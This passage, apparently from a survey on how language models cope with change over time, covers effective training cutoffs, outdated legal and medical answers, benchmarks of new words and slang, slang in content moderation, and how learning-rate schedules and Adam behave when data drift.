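The decline on the citation task is also only weak evidence that the model's knowledge is out of date. The candidate list contained the papers cited anywhere in the source paper, so longer reference lists would make the task harder. A raw benchmark score doesn't account for such changes in difficulty, whereas excess loss does, because it compares the old model with one trained on data from the year being tested.

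Even so, a developer choosing a model should prefer recent scores. Across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, Thomas and colleagues found that older results predicted future performance less well. Predicting this year's score from last year's alone gave an average error about a third lower than predicting it from the average of all earlier years. On a test of sorting scientific papers by subject, a developer using the long-run average would have chosen Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 years studied, although Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode was the best model in ten of them.

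### Why a stated cutoff overstates what a model knows

Developers usually give one training cutoff for the whole model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that date describes the text a model has learned. The paper defined the effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that matches the model most closely.

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each from every month between April 2016 and April 2023.
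2. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version.
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme values.
4. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

The training data for Pythia, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and the model's effective cutoff was also March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023.

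Most of these older versions came from Common Crawl. A crawl made in 2023 still contains Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and never update them. Falcon's web data ran to February 2023 and excluded Wikipedia's own site. A model trained on this data alone still matched Wikipedia as it was around January 2020, because it had learned from copies on other sites.

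Deduplication, which removes repeated documents from training data, should reduce this problem, but it often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. It can also remove useful repeats. Pythia's training data included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times by design, which helped that version outweigh older ones. A second Pythia model, trained after deduplication had removed those repeats, had an earlier effective cutoff.

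The effective cutoff is only a rough guide to the answers a model will give. Low perplexity on a 2019 article means its wording is familiar to the model, and most of the article may still be true. The lowest perplexity is also often spread over many months. For New York Times articles grouped by publication date, the models' effective cutoffs matched the end of their web data in early 2020. A model can therefore be up to date on one source and years behind on another.

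A second reason to discount the stated cutoff date is that people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an election produces 100 web pages in its first month and another 900 over the next three years. A crawl at the end of the first month would contain only a tenth of that coverage. A lag like this would weaken a model's knowledge of the last months before any cutoff, even if its training data contained no old copies.

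*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) describes a similar problem with Vietnam's reform of its provinces. The law passed on 12 June 2025, and the new local units began work on 1 July. A model whose training text ends between those dates may have learned about the reform but not which places it moved.

More recent studies score models' answers instead of measuring perplexity, so they can also cover models whose weights are secret. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates when the average dropped. Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 until late 2024, close to its declared cutoff of November 2024. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff the study lists for it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and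 then to 0.05 in December 2024, just before its declared cutoff of January 2025.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's two drops may come from separate phases of training. But in their results, the first drop for Kimi K2, Mistral Medium 3 and the largest Gemma 3 model also falls in the second half of February 2023. These models come from different developers, so a shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the available web data or harder questions from that month on. Refusals also complicate the result, because they lower the score even if the model has learned the fact. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 29% of questions before its first drop and 47% between the two.

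*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) checked 18 recurring facts in two small OLMo 2 models with a cutoff around 2023. The models gave current answers for some facts and years-old answers for others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and recommends using the model's release date as the safe upper limit.

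### Missing facts, outnumbered facts and changed style

A language model can do worse on new text for three reasons. A fact may be missing from the training data. The new fact may be there, but the outdated version may appear far more often. People may also have started writing about different things in a different way.

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether models were missing facts by asking them 438 questions about who held government posts in 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as they moved the end of the pretraining data further back from 2019. They also gave models news articles from 2009 along with questions about them. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored exactly the same as one trained on text up to the end of 2009, so a year of drift had not damaged the ability to find answers in a supplied article.

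When a model lacks a fact, it may give an outdated answer or invent one that was never correct. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as separate errors because only the outdated answer comes from something the model learned correctly.

Training can teach a language model an outdated answer because that answer appears more often in the text than the current one. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, note that training text contains many answers to the question of who is president now, so a model can give the name mentioned most often. Suppose 900 documents name the old minister and 100 name her successor, all in the same undated sentence. A model minimises its average loss by giving the old name a probability of 0.9 and the new one 0.1, so a model that fits this data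 perfectly will usually name the wrong minister. If the documents include dates, the model can learn both answers and choose between them when a question mentions a date.

Phan and Nguyen tested 67 language models on Vietnam's reform, which reduced 63 provinces to 34, and found that at least 20 had learned about it. However, 14 of those 20 still used the old provinces by default. When asked without a date which province an old address belongs to, they gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

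The position of the date also mattered in a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses. With today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and reasoning turned off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. With the date in the question and reasoning turned on, 7 of 8 models never gave only the old province.

Phan and Nguyen didn't measure how often each map appears in the training data, so frequency is a plausible but untested explanation. An old address also contains names of wards and districts that appear mostly in old documents, which may make a model more likely to give the old province. The effect seems weaker for other facts. Phan and Nguyen cite a study of people in official positions, in which four models preferred the earlier holder in only 4% to 10% of the changes examined. Adding a date corrected most of those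 cases.

New words and changes in topic and style can raise a language model's loss even when the facts it learned are still true. In the experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, perplexity rose fastest for names and numbers, but ordinary nouns accounted for most of the overall increase because they are so common. Perplexity also rose faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) examines a much longer time gap, using models trained only on Polish texts published between 1800 and 1918. The largest model predicted words from that period better than two modern Polish models, one of which was far larger, and kept the old spelling when continuing old text. It was much worse at predicting words that entered Polish after 1918.

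Average loss can be a poor guide to practical harm. A model may have high loss throughout an article on a new topic and still answer questions about it correctly. A change in the law may alter only one word in a thousand, which barely affects the average loss, but may reverse the correct answer to a legal question.

### Superseded answers in law and medicine

One German case in *Asking For An Old Friend* depends on a change of this kind. In February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024, the law required a signed, written objection, so the email would have been invalid. Since 1 January 2025, it has required only text form, which includes email.

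Prior and colleagues tested two models on 115 questions like this one, about German laws amended after 1 November 2024. The models had no access to search or to the text of the law.

| Result | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | 40% | 24% |
| Correct version of the law | 14% | 5% |
| Fully correct reasoning | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals | 0 | 22 |

Many of the questions have only two outcomes, such as valid or invalid, so guessing would get about half of them right. Both models did worse than that, as one would expect if they were applying the old law. Refusals explain part of Claude Sonnet 3.7's low score, but excluding them, it was still right on only 28 of 93 questions. The prompt may have encouraged refusals, since it told the models to rely solely on the legal texts provided, and this test provided none.

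Both models reached the correct outcome in 83% to 87% of cases when Prior and colleagues supplied provisions from the version of the law in force on the date of the case, so the models could evidently apply the new rules when given them. A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed closely with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192. The researchers deliberately chose questions for which the amendment matters, so the results don't measure the error rate for legal questions in general.

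Outdated training text isn't the only reason for these errors. Prior and colleagues also wrote 113 questions about cases from before an amendment, to which the older law applies. One question was whether the police could order a blood test without a judge's approval in March 2017, five months before an amendment allowed it. ChatGPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome in 50% of these cases and applied the correct version of the law in 35%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 35% and 15%. These laws were in force well before the models' cutoffs, so some of the difficulty must come from recalling a statute's exact wording and matching it to a date.

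Medical knowledge also changes as new studies appear. Prior and colleagues describe earlier work by Vladika and colleagues, who tested eight models on medical questions whose accepted answers had changed. The models did much worse when a question required the current answer, and they often gave the old one. The proposed explanation is that older literature dominates the training data, which would mean that old answers outnumber current ones.

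In one example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers requires intervention. The European Union made that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge ends, which the researchers estimate to be October 2023. The model answered from older American standards, which allow higher levels, and didn't say that its information might be out of date. However, a new European limit doesn't replace an American rule, so the mistake may have been about which standards applied as well as about the date.

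## New words, slang and changed meanings

Vocabulary changes along with the facts it describes. People coin new words, such as "doomscrolling", the habit of reading bad news online for far too long. They also give old words new senses. For example, drivers of electric cars call a petrol or diesel car an "ice" when it takes up a charging space. Both examples come from *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024), a benchmark of English neologisms (new words and new senses of old ones). A word can also become more or less offensive while still referring to the same thing. According to *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese term for "little fairy" still refers to a young woman, but it is one of many harmless-looking terms that can now be derogatory.

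A new word is a string that a language model has rarely or never processed. When an existing word changes its meaning or tone, the model has processed it before, but what it learned about the word no longer holds.

### How a model handles an unfamiliar word

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words and fragments from a fixed list that the developers compiled before training. The list also contains single characters or bytes, so the tokeniser can divide any string, including new words. It might divide "doomscrolling" into "doom", "scroll" and "ing", but a word with no familiar parts ends up as fragments of one or two letters.

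Zheng and colleagues found that the tokeniser of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, splits words for new concepts, such as "long covid", into shorter pieces than other kinds of neologism. These words averaged 2.36 characters per token, compared with 2.98 for words built from existing parts and 3.24 for old words with new senses. The researchers also put neologisms into gaps in passages and compared the perplexity with that of the same passages filled with 5,000 common words. Ranked from lowest to highest perplexity, the neologisms came 463rd on average, while ordinary words chosen to fit the gap came 45th.

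Fragmentation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to understanding, though. Words for new concepts had the shortest fragments and the highest perplexity, yet the models defined and translated them better than the other kinds. Old words with new senses had the lowest perplexity, but the models defined and translated them correctly least often. Watching for a rise in average loss, the usual way to detect that text has drifted, can therefore miss the words that models handle worst. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because about 70% of the words for new concepts came from a search for news articles that explained them, and the models may have been trained on similar explanations.

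A model can misread a term made of familiar parts. One model described an "angel shot" as a cocktail of whiskey and cream, but the phrase is code for telling a bartender that a customer is in danger. *KoAGE*, a benchmark of Korean neologisms (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), reports a similar error with *naesegabul*. The word was misread as a combination of "next life" and "advance payment", but it shortens a different phrase.

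Models are better at guessing a new word's meaning from its parts when the parts make the meaning clear. Proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of the most transparent Korean words that appeared after their training cutoff, but only 1.9% of the least transparent. A correct definition of a very new word is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the word.

### When the old sense is far more common

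Suppose people start to call a bad-tempered person a "kettle". In the training text, 99 uses of the word refer to the appliance for every one that refers to a person. The model then has to interpret "Who invited the kettle?", a sentence that is 20 times as likely from a writer who means the person. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the new sense are its odds in the training text multiplied by the strength of this evidence:

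odds of the new sense = (1/99) × 20 = 20/99

This is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%, so a model that fitted its training text perfectly would still give the appliance sense the higher probability. If writers now used the two senses equally often, the odds would be 1 × 20, and the correct probability would be 20/21, or about 95%.

More context can overcome the old ratio. A second independent clue of the same strength would raise the model's figure to about 80%, and a third to about 99%. The problem is worst in short messages, where people use much of their slang.

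This example is a label shift in which the label is the word's sense, so a developer who knew the current ratio of senses could correct for the shift without teaching the model anything about kettles. If the new sense had never appeared in training, its odds in this calculation would be zero, and no context could raise them. Real models can do better because they can work out an unknown meaning from the rest of a sentence.

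### What 21 models know of new Korean words

Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 Korean neologisms and recorded the year of the earliest use they could find for each. About 70% came from published studies of new Korean words. A program found the rest in newspapers, chat messages, video comments and web searches, and a language model checked those words. A human annotator accepted 95.5% of 200 words sampled from the automatic collection.

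The researchers then tested 21 models with cutoffs between 2021 and 2026, using words from 2020 onwards. They compared each word's date with each model's cutoff, so a word could be old for one model and new for another. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Proprietary models, before cutoff | Proprietary models, after cutoff | Open models, before cutoff | Open models, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
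| Define the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Define it with one example sentence | 51.7% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 15.3% |
| Choose it to fill a gap in a sentence | 91.1% | 83.3% | 76.5% | 59.8% |

The open models were fairly small, with 7 to 33 billion weights, so their lower scores are weak evidence about open models in general. The definition scoring was also strict, because partly correct definitions counted as wrong, as did "don't know", which models were prompted to answer instead of guessing.

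One example sentence helped a great deal. Only about three quarters of the words had a suitable example, so the first two rows don't cover exactly the same words. But when given an example, the proprietary models correctly defined 39.8% of the pre-cutoff words and 25.8% of the post-cutoff words that they had failed to define without one.

Accuracy starts to fall well before the cutoff. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cutoff is February 2026, defined 69% of the web-collected words from 2020, 42% of those from 2025 and 26% of those from 2026. In an analysis of five models, each defined 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. Some models scored much lower on words from their cutoff year in a further check of all 12 models with a published cutoff, including Solar Pro 4 at 1.1%.

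Like news events, new words take time to accumulate mentions, which helps explain this early decline. In the researchers' collection of documents, words in their first two years had a median of 6 mentions, while those at least five years old had 14. Words with more mentions were easier for models to define, but older words were easier even after the researchers accounted for the number of mentions. This remaining effect of age may exist because a small collection only roughly indicates how often a word appeared in a model's training data.

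Proprietary models defined 37% of institutional terms, such as names for policies and social groups, but only 27% of colloquial words. Many institutional terms are strings of ordinary nouns, while half of the colloquial words are blends or abbreviations, which drop syllables a reader would need to work out the meaning. Giving the models an example sentence helped most with blends, adding about 25 points.

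### Why choosing a word is easier than defining it

Models that couldn't define a word could usually put it in the right sentence. On those words, the proprietary models chose the right option out of four 85.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A model can fill a gap in a sentence just by comparing the options. Suppose the sentence describes an awkward silence after a bad joke, and the options are an abbreviation the model hasn't learned, another abbreviation that refers to food, an ordinary word that clashes with the sentence and an unrelated expression. The model can choose the unfamiliar abbreviation by eliminating the other three options, without having learned exactly what it means. To define the abbreviation, the model has to state what it refers to and how people use it, with no options to compare.

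Strict scoring accounts for much of the gap between the tasks. On the words that appeared in both tests, proprietary models gave fully correct definitions from an example sentence 50.3% of the time and chose correctly 90.4% of the time. Counting partly correct definitions raises the first figure to 80.6%. A model that can define a new word only roughly is useful in conversation but might mislead someone who asks for its exact meaning.

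Searching the web helped more than an example sentence. Kim and colleagues tested three models on words from after their cutoffs, each with its vendor's own search tool:

| Model | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

A web page can state the definition that a model would have to infer from an example. Even after a search, no model gave a fully correct definition for nine of the 46 words that were too new for all three. The tests used 46 to 55 words per model, so the percentages are imprecise. The researchers had also found many of the newest words through web searches, so a search tool is more likely to find them too. Slang used only in private chats would be harder to look up.

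### English and Chinese benchmarks

The Korean results can't separate the effect of a new word from everything else that makes a sentence hard. Zheng and colleagues tested for that effect in English by replacing the new word in each of 100 sentences with an established one that also fitted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three commercial translation services correctly translated 34% to 47% of the original sentences into Chinese, and 67% to 73% of the altered ones. The replacements weren't exact synonyms, so some may have been easier to translate for other reasons. Still, such a large difference from changing one word is good evidence that new words themselves cause errors, at least in models of that period.

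Translations of the more recent words were worse, but words from before 2020 caused trouble too. GPT-4 also mistranslated many words it appeared to understand. When it had passed all three other tests on a neologism, including a definition and a gap to fill, it translated only 53% of the sentences well. Adding a new word to the training data may therefore not be enough for a model to use it properly in every task.

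In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) tested language models on terms from dictionary updates. They chose 300 terms for each year, split equally among new words, new phrases and old words with new meanings. A language model wrote the questions and people removed the faulty ones, leaving 744 for 2022 and 715 for 2023. Accuracy was more than 20% lower when a model didn't understand the new term in the question. Models with later training cutoffs had learned only some of the terms, and different companies' models had learned different ones.

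That loss doesn't apply to new vocabulary in general, because Deng and colleagues deliberately chose terms whose meaning GPT-4 couldn't guess from the spelling. Dictionaries also tend to add a word only after it is established, so a term from the 2023 updates may have been in use for years. A word's earliest known use, which the Korean benchmark relies on, is a better guide to whether a model could have seen it before its cutoff.

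*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these comparisons, tested 18 models on 4,759 Chinese expressions, including puns, number codes and abbreviations. For example, people write "886" for "bye-bye" because the digits sound similar in Mandarin. Kimi-K2.5 did best, defining 67.7% correctly, and most of the open models were below 40%.

GPT-5.1 defined only 50.9%, less than any of the leading Chinese models. The gap was especially large for abbreviations made from the romanised spelling of Chinese words, where GPT-5.1 scored 47.4% and Kimi-K2.5 scored 76.6%. Such gaps probably depend more on how much informal Chinese text a model learned from than on its cutoff. Zhao and colleagues don't divide the results by each model's cutoff, so the scores don't separate words that appeared after training from words the model failed to learn.

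Models sometimes defined an expression correctly but couldn't identify the phrase it was based on. Kimi-K2.5 failed to recover the original phrase for 27.9% of the Chinese-character puns it could define. For example, it correctly explained a pun on a phrase for losing one's wits, but gave a word for dementia as the original phrase. Models often answered with a similar meaning instead of the exact words. This would matter for a search tool or filter that has to match a pun to its source.

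Example sentences also helped here. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had all failed to define the same 1,058 expressions. With one example, the models defined 37% to 50% of these, and with three examples, 53% to 67%. A language model with access to the reference definitions wrote the examples, so they may have been clearer than ordinary posts.

### Measuring a change of meaning

Kim and colleagues left out old words with new senses because the new senses are hard to date. Dated text shows when a new word was first used, but an old word looks the same when it takes on a new sense.

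Researchers can track such changes with word vectors, lists of numbers that reflect the contexts in which a word appears. One method trains a separate set of vectors on the text of each period. The axes of the two sets are arbitrary, so the researcher rotates one set until most words are as close as possible to their positions in the other. Words that remain far from their old position may have changed meaning. Another method uses a single language model to produce a separate vector for each use of a word, then compares the vectors from the two periods.

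The usual measure is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Suppose uses of "kettle" for the appliance have the vector (1, 0) and uses for a person have the vector (0, 1):

| Share of uses in the new sense | Average vector | Distance from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | (0.99, 0.01) | 0 |
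| 10% | (0.90, 0.10) | about 0.005 |
| 50% | (0.50, 0.50) | about 0.29 |

The new sense becomes ten times as common between the first two rows, yet the average barely changes. Clustering the individual uses could reveal the new sense sooner, because the uses that refer to people would form their own small cluster.

A large distance between a word's old and new vectors doesn't prove that its meaning changed. The word "mask" appeared in very different articles in 2020 than in 2019, but it still meant a face covering. A word's tone can also change while its vector hardly moves, because people can use the word as a compliment or as an insult in almost identical sentences.

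Vectors can show that usage has changed, but not whether a particular model understands the new sense. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 850 Chinese words. One literally means "fish farming", but people now also use it for keeping several romantic prospects at once. In one task, the model defined the word without any context. In another, it had to pick which of four sentences containing the word used the new sense.

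| Model | Defines the new sense | Picks the sentence with the new sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 67.1% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.3% | 83.8% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that current models handle different senses in context well. But the test is easier than it looks, because three of the four sentences use the standard meaning and a model can pick the odd one out without knowing what the word means there. That would explain Llama 3.2 11B's high score. The definition task may be too harsh, since a word on its own gives a model little reason to prefer a recent sense to the standard one. The models' true level of understanding probably lies between the two scores.

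Changed senses were no harder to define than new words in this benchmark. GPT-5.1 scored 54.9% on changed senses and 49.1% on newly coined words, and Kimi-K2.5 scored about the same on both. Changed senses were the hardest to define in the earlier English results, but those results came from different models and a different language.

### Slang in content moderation

Online platforms use automatic filters to find abusive posts, but slang can get past a filter trained on older posts. On Chinese social media, for example, "Android" can be an insult for people the writer considers poor or tasteless. A filter trained only on posts where the word means the phone system has no basis for flagging it.

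Cui and colleagues collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have an abusive, sexual or otherwise harmful use. They tested moderation systems on 624 sentences with neologisms (490 harmful, 134 not) and 368 general sentences without them, some harmful and some safe. Perspective API, Google's service for detecting toxic text, classified 73.9% of the general sentences correctly but only 25.8% of those with neologisms. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 65.3%.

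Some of that drop occurs because a much larger share of the neologism set is harmful. A filter that approves everything would be right on 55% of the general set but only 21% of the neologism set, and Baidu's moderation service had exactly those scores. A fairer comparison uses the share of harmful sentences that each system detected. The figures below for general sentences are estimates from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines the share of harmful sentences detected with the share of alarms that were correct).

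| System | Harmful sentences without neologisms | Harmful sentences with neologisms |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | about 43% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | about 87% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 93% | 92% |

The first two systems show a real loss, but Gemini 3 Flash shows almost none. Cui and colleagues attribute the better results of recent models to more up-to-date knowledge. Size also seems to matter. Within the same generation of models, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion weights detected 77.5% of the harmful sentences with neologisms, while the 7-billion version detected 62.1%.

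Platforms can't always run the largest models on every post. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), a study of how slang spreads on Reddit, tested only small open models because it had to process about 100 million posts and comments. It notes that slang is particularly hard to detect when it reuses an existing word.

Cui and colleagues improved the smaller Qwen2.5 by fine-tuning it on 1,595 examples and teaching it to search the web for suspicious terms. It then detected 92.9% of the harmful sentences with neologisms, slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash. A version trained without the search tool detected 87.6%, so most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Search helped more with terms that the original model didn't know, raising detection from 85.2% to 94.1%. The version without search also often gave the wrong reason for a correct decision.

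The test favours search, because the researchers counted a term as harmful only if the top Google results for it showed a harmful use. This avoids flagging a word because of one person's private joke, but it also excludes insults too new to be explained online, which moderators may need to catch before they spread.

People sometimes change their slang to avoid moderation. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines communities around otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, nearly 40% of the toxic passages were disguised, for example with slang, initials or words that sound alike. Community slang and memes accounted for 26.5% of the toxic passages. Disguised posts received an average of 26.8 comments, compared with 8.4 for openly toxic ones. The study identifies about 320 toxic Chinese terms and 85 English ones that were missing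 from standard word lists, and proposes a weekly search for new terms, with people reviewing the candidates. Updating a filter to catch the latest terms gives users a reason to invent others, so deploying the filter can itself contribute to distribution shift.

A model can identify a term's current meaning and still make the wrong decision. In one test by Cui and colleagues, the fine-tuned model identified "little fairy" as potentially derogatory but approved an abusive sentence containing the term because the surrounding words were about acting cute.

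## Learning rates and optimiser memory when the data change

A developer who wants a filter to catch this month's slang has to train it again. How well the filter adapts depends partly on the learning rate, which scales each training step, and on how long earlier gradients continue to influence the optimiser's updates. Neither affects a released model, because its weights are frozen.

### Why the learning rate usually falls

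Many training runs lower the learning rate along half a cosine wave. After a short warm-up, the rate at step n of N is

η(n) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min) × (1 + cos(πn/N))

If the learning rate peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and decays to a minimum of 3 × 10⁻⁵, it is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through training and about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ after 90% of the steps.

Lowering the learning rate during training works well when the data distribution is fixed, because each gradient is computed from a small batch and only estimates the gradient for the whole dataset. Near the best weights, the noise in these estimates makes large steps keep moving the model away from them, while smaller steps let more of the noise from different batches cancel out.

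A cosine schedule also gives the last data very little influence. In the example, the final tenth of the run accounts for about 2% of the learning rate summed over all steps. This does no harm when developers have shuffled the data, since the final tenth resembles the rest. If they fed in text in date order, the newest text would change the weights least. Developers must also set N, the number of steps, in advance. If another year of text arrives after step N, the learning rate is already at its minimum.

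### The trade-off between drift and noise

When the best weights keep moving, a model with a very small learning rate falls behind them. Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *Adapt or Forget*, quote a bound on this tracking error for stochastic gradient descent, the plain update rule applied to random batches. Let a be the learning rate and D the distance the best weights move per step. Let m be the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient grows with distance from the best weights, and s the variance of the gradient noise. After many steps, the main terms of the bound on the squared error are

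(1/(am)) × [D² + (1 − am/2)D² + (1 − am/2)²D² + …] + sa/m

The bracket adds up the target's past movements and counts older ones less, because training has had more time to respond to them. It is a geometric series with the sum 2D²/(am), so

squared error ≈ 2D²/(a²m²) + sa/m

Raising a reduces the drift part and increases the noise part. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−4D²/(a³m²) + s/m = 0, so a = (4D²/(ms))^(1/3)

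The best learning rate is zero only if D is zero. The table uses m = s = 1 and D = 0.001.

| Learning rate | Drift part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.016 (the best) | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 | 2 |

These totals leave out a constant factor that the bound doesn't specify, so they indicate how the error changes with a but not how large the error is. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) has 2 in place of 4 in the formula for the best rate, which would make the best rate 0.013 here.

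Drift is easier to understand in a model with a single weight and a quadratic loss. If the learning rate is a and the loss has curvature m, each step closes a fraction am of the gap between the weight and its target. The target also moves by D each step, so the gap settles at D/(am). With a = 0.001, m = 1 and D = 0.001, the gap settles at 1, so the weight is 1,000 steps behind the target.

That calculation assumes the target always moves in the same direction. If it moves at random, many of its movements cancel out, and the best rate in the single-weight model is about D/√s, or 0.001 here, the same small rate that failed badly under steady drift. Web text seems closer to steady drift, since Thomas and colleagues found that its mix of subjects moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. In a workshop where the light alternates between day and night, the drift is not steady.

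The theory can't give a learning rate for a real language model, because it assumes a loss with one lowest point, which neural networks don't have, and because nobody knows D for next year's text. It does allow lowering the rate, but the usual schedule lowers it too far when the data drift. Cutler and colleagues recommend starting high and repeatedly moving halfway towards the best constant rate, for example from 0.5 to 0.26, 0.14 and 0.08. When noise is large compared with drift, this reaches a low error sooner than using the best constant rate from the start.

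### Momentum and old gradients

Most optimisers also use earlier gradients. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the current one, which smooths out noise between batches. But after the data change, some of the remembered gradients still point towards the old target. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) proves that gradient descent with strong momentum lags behind a moving target for a time, however carefully a developer tunes it. In the paper's tests on small drifting problems, more momentum made tracking worse.

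The penalty from momentum probably matters most when the target moves quickly or changes direction. In the single-weight model with slow, steady drift, a momentum of 0.9 acts much like a tenfold increase in the learning rate, so lowering the rate removes most of the difference.

### How Adam reacts to a sudden change

Adam, which Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, call the default optimiser for deep networks, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is of the gradient g and the other of its square:

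u ← β₁u + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

new weight = old weight − η × [u/(1 − β₁ᵗ)] / (√[v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)] + ε)

Here t counts the steps since training began, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and dividing them by 1 − βᵗ corrects for that. If the gradients are steady, each step is about η in size, whether the gradients are large or small.

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how long past gradients affect Adam's updates. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, u mostly reflects the last 10 or so gradients and v the last 1,000. When the data change and the model's predictions suddenly get worse, the gradients grow. The average gradient u soon grows too, but v still reflects the old, smaller gradients, so Adam divides a large number by a small one and takes larger steps.

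Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out the effect for a gradient that stays constant for a long time and then becomes k times as large. At the nth step after the change, the step size relative to the intended one is

[β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)]

For a very large k and decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, the step is at once 3.2 times its intended size and reaches about 6.6 times near step 12. The formula gives these peaks:

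| Rise in the gradient | Decay rates 0.9 and 0.999 | Decay rates 0.9 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| 10 times | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Very large | 6.6 | 1.1 |

Zhou and colleagues report that recent large-scale training increasingly uses settings such as β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, for which the overshoot almost disappears. The overshoot is therefore a smaller danger in language-model pretraining than in projects that keep β₂ at 0.999.

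A long memory can also slow learning. If the gradient falls to a tenth of its old size, the formula gives an update that is still only 16% of its intended size after 1,000 steps with β₂ = 0.999. With β₂ = 0.95, the update is back to 79% after 100 steps.

In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the overshoot in an extreme case. They trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then replaced the labels with new random ones and continued training. With default settings, Adam soon diverged and disabled most of the network's units, even though a fresh network could learn the same task perfectly. A larger ε and a shorter memory for v prevented this. Few real changes in data are this severe, since new text doesn't contradict everything a language model has learned.

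### Resetting Adam's clock

Ellis and colleagues proposed a one-line remedy called Adam-Rel, which resets t to zero whenever the training objective changes but keeps both running averages. Adam's bias corrections then multiply the step by √(1 − β₂ⁿ)/(1 − β₁ⁿ), where n is the number of steps since the reset. After a very large rise in the gradient, this factor cancels the overshoot exactly. If the gradient doesn't rise, the factor temporarily shrinks the steps, to about 32% of their intended size at first and 15% by step 12.

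They tested it in reinforcement learning, where the objective changes often because the system learns from its own changing behaviour. For DQN, a standard method, on a set of Atari games, the scores on a scale where 100% is human-level play were:

| Optimiser | Score |
|---|---|
| Adam-Rel | 65.7% |
| Adam | 28.8% |
| Adam with both averages and t reset | 23.5% |

With PPO, another standard method, Adam-Rel beat Adam on 33 of 55 games. Also erasing the averages gave worse results than ordinary Adam with both methods, so the old gradients must still have been useful after the objective changed.

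Ellis and colleagues suggest that the temporarily smaller steps help in the same way as lowering the learning rate. The improvement probably doesn't come from preventing sixfold steps. When they measured gradients during PPO training in another game, the gradients rose by only about 29% under Adam after each change, and for a rise of that size the formula gives a peak step of 1.27 times the usual size.

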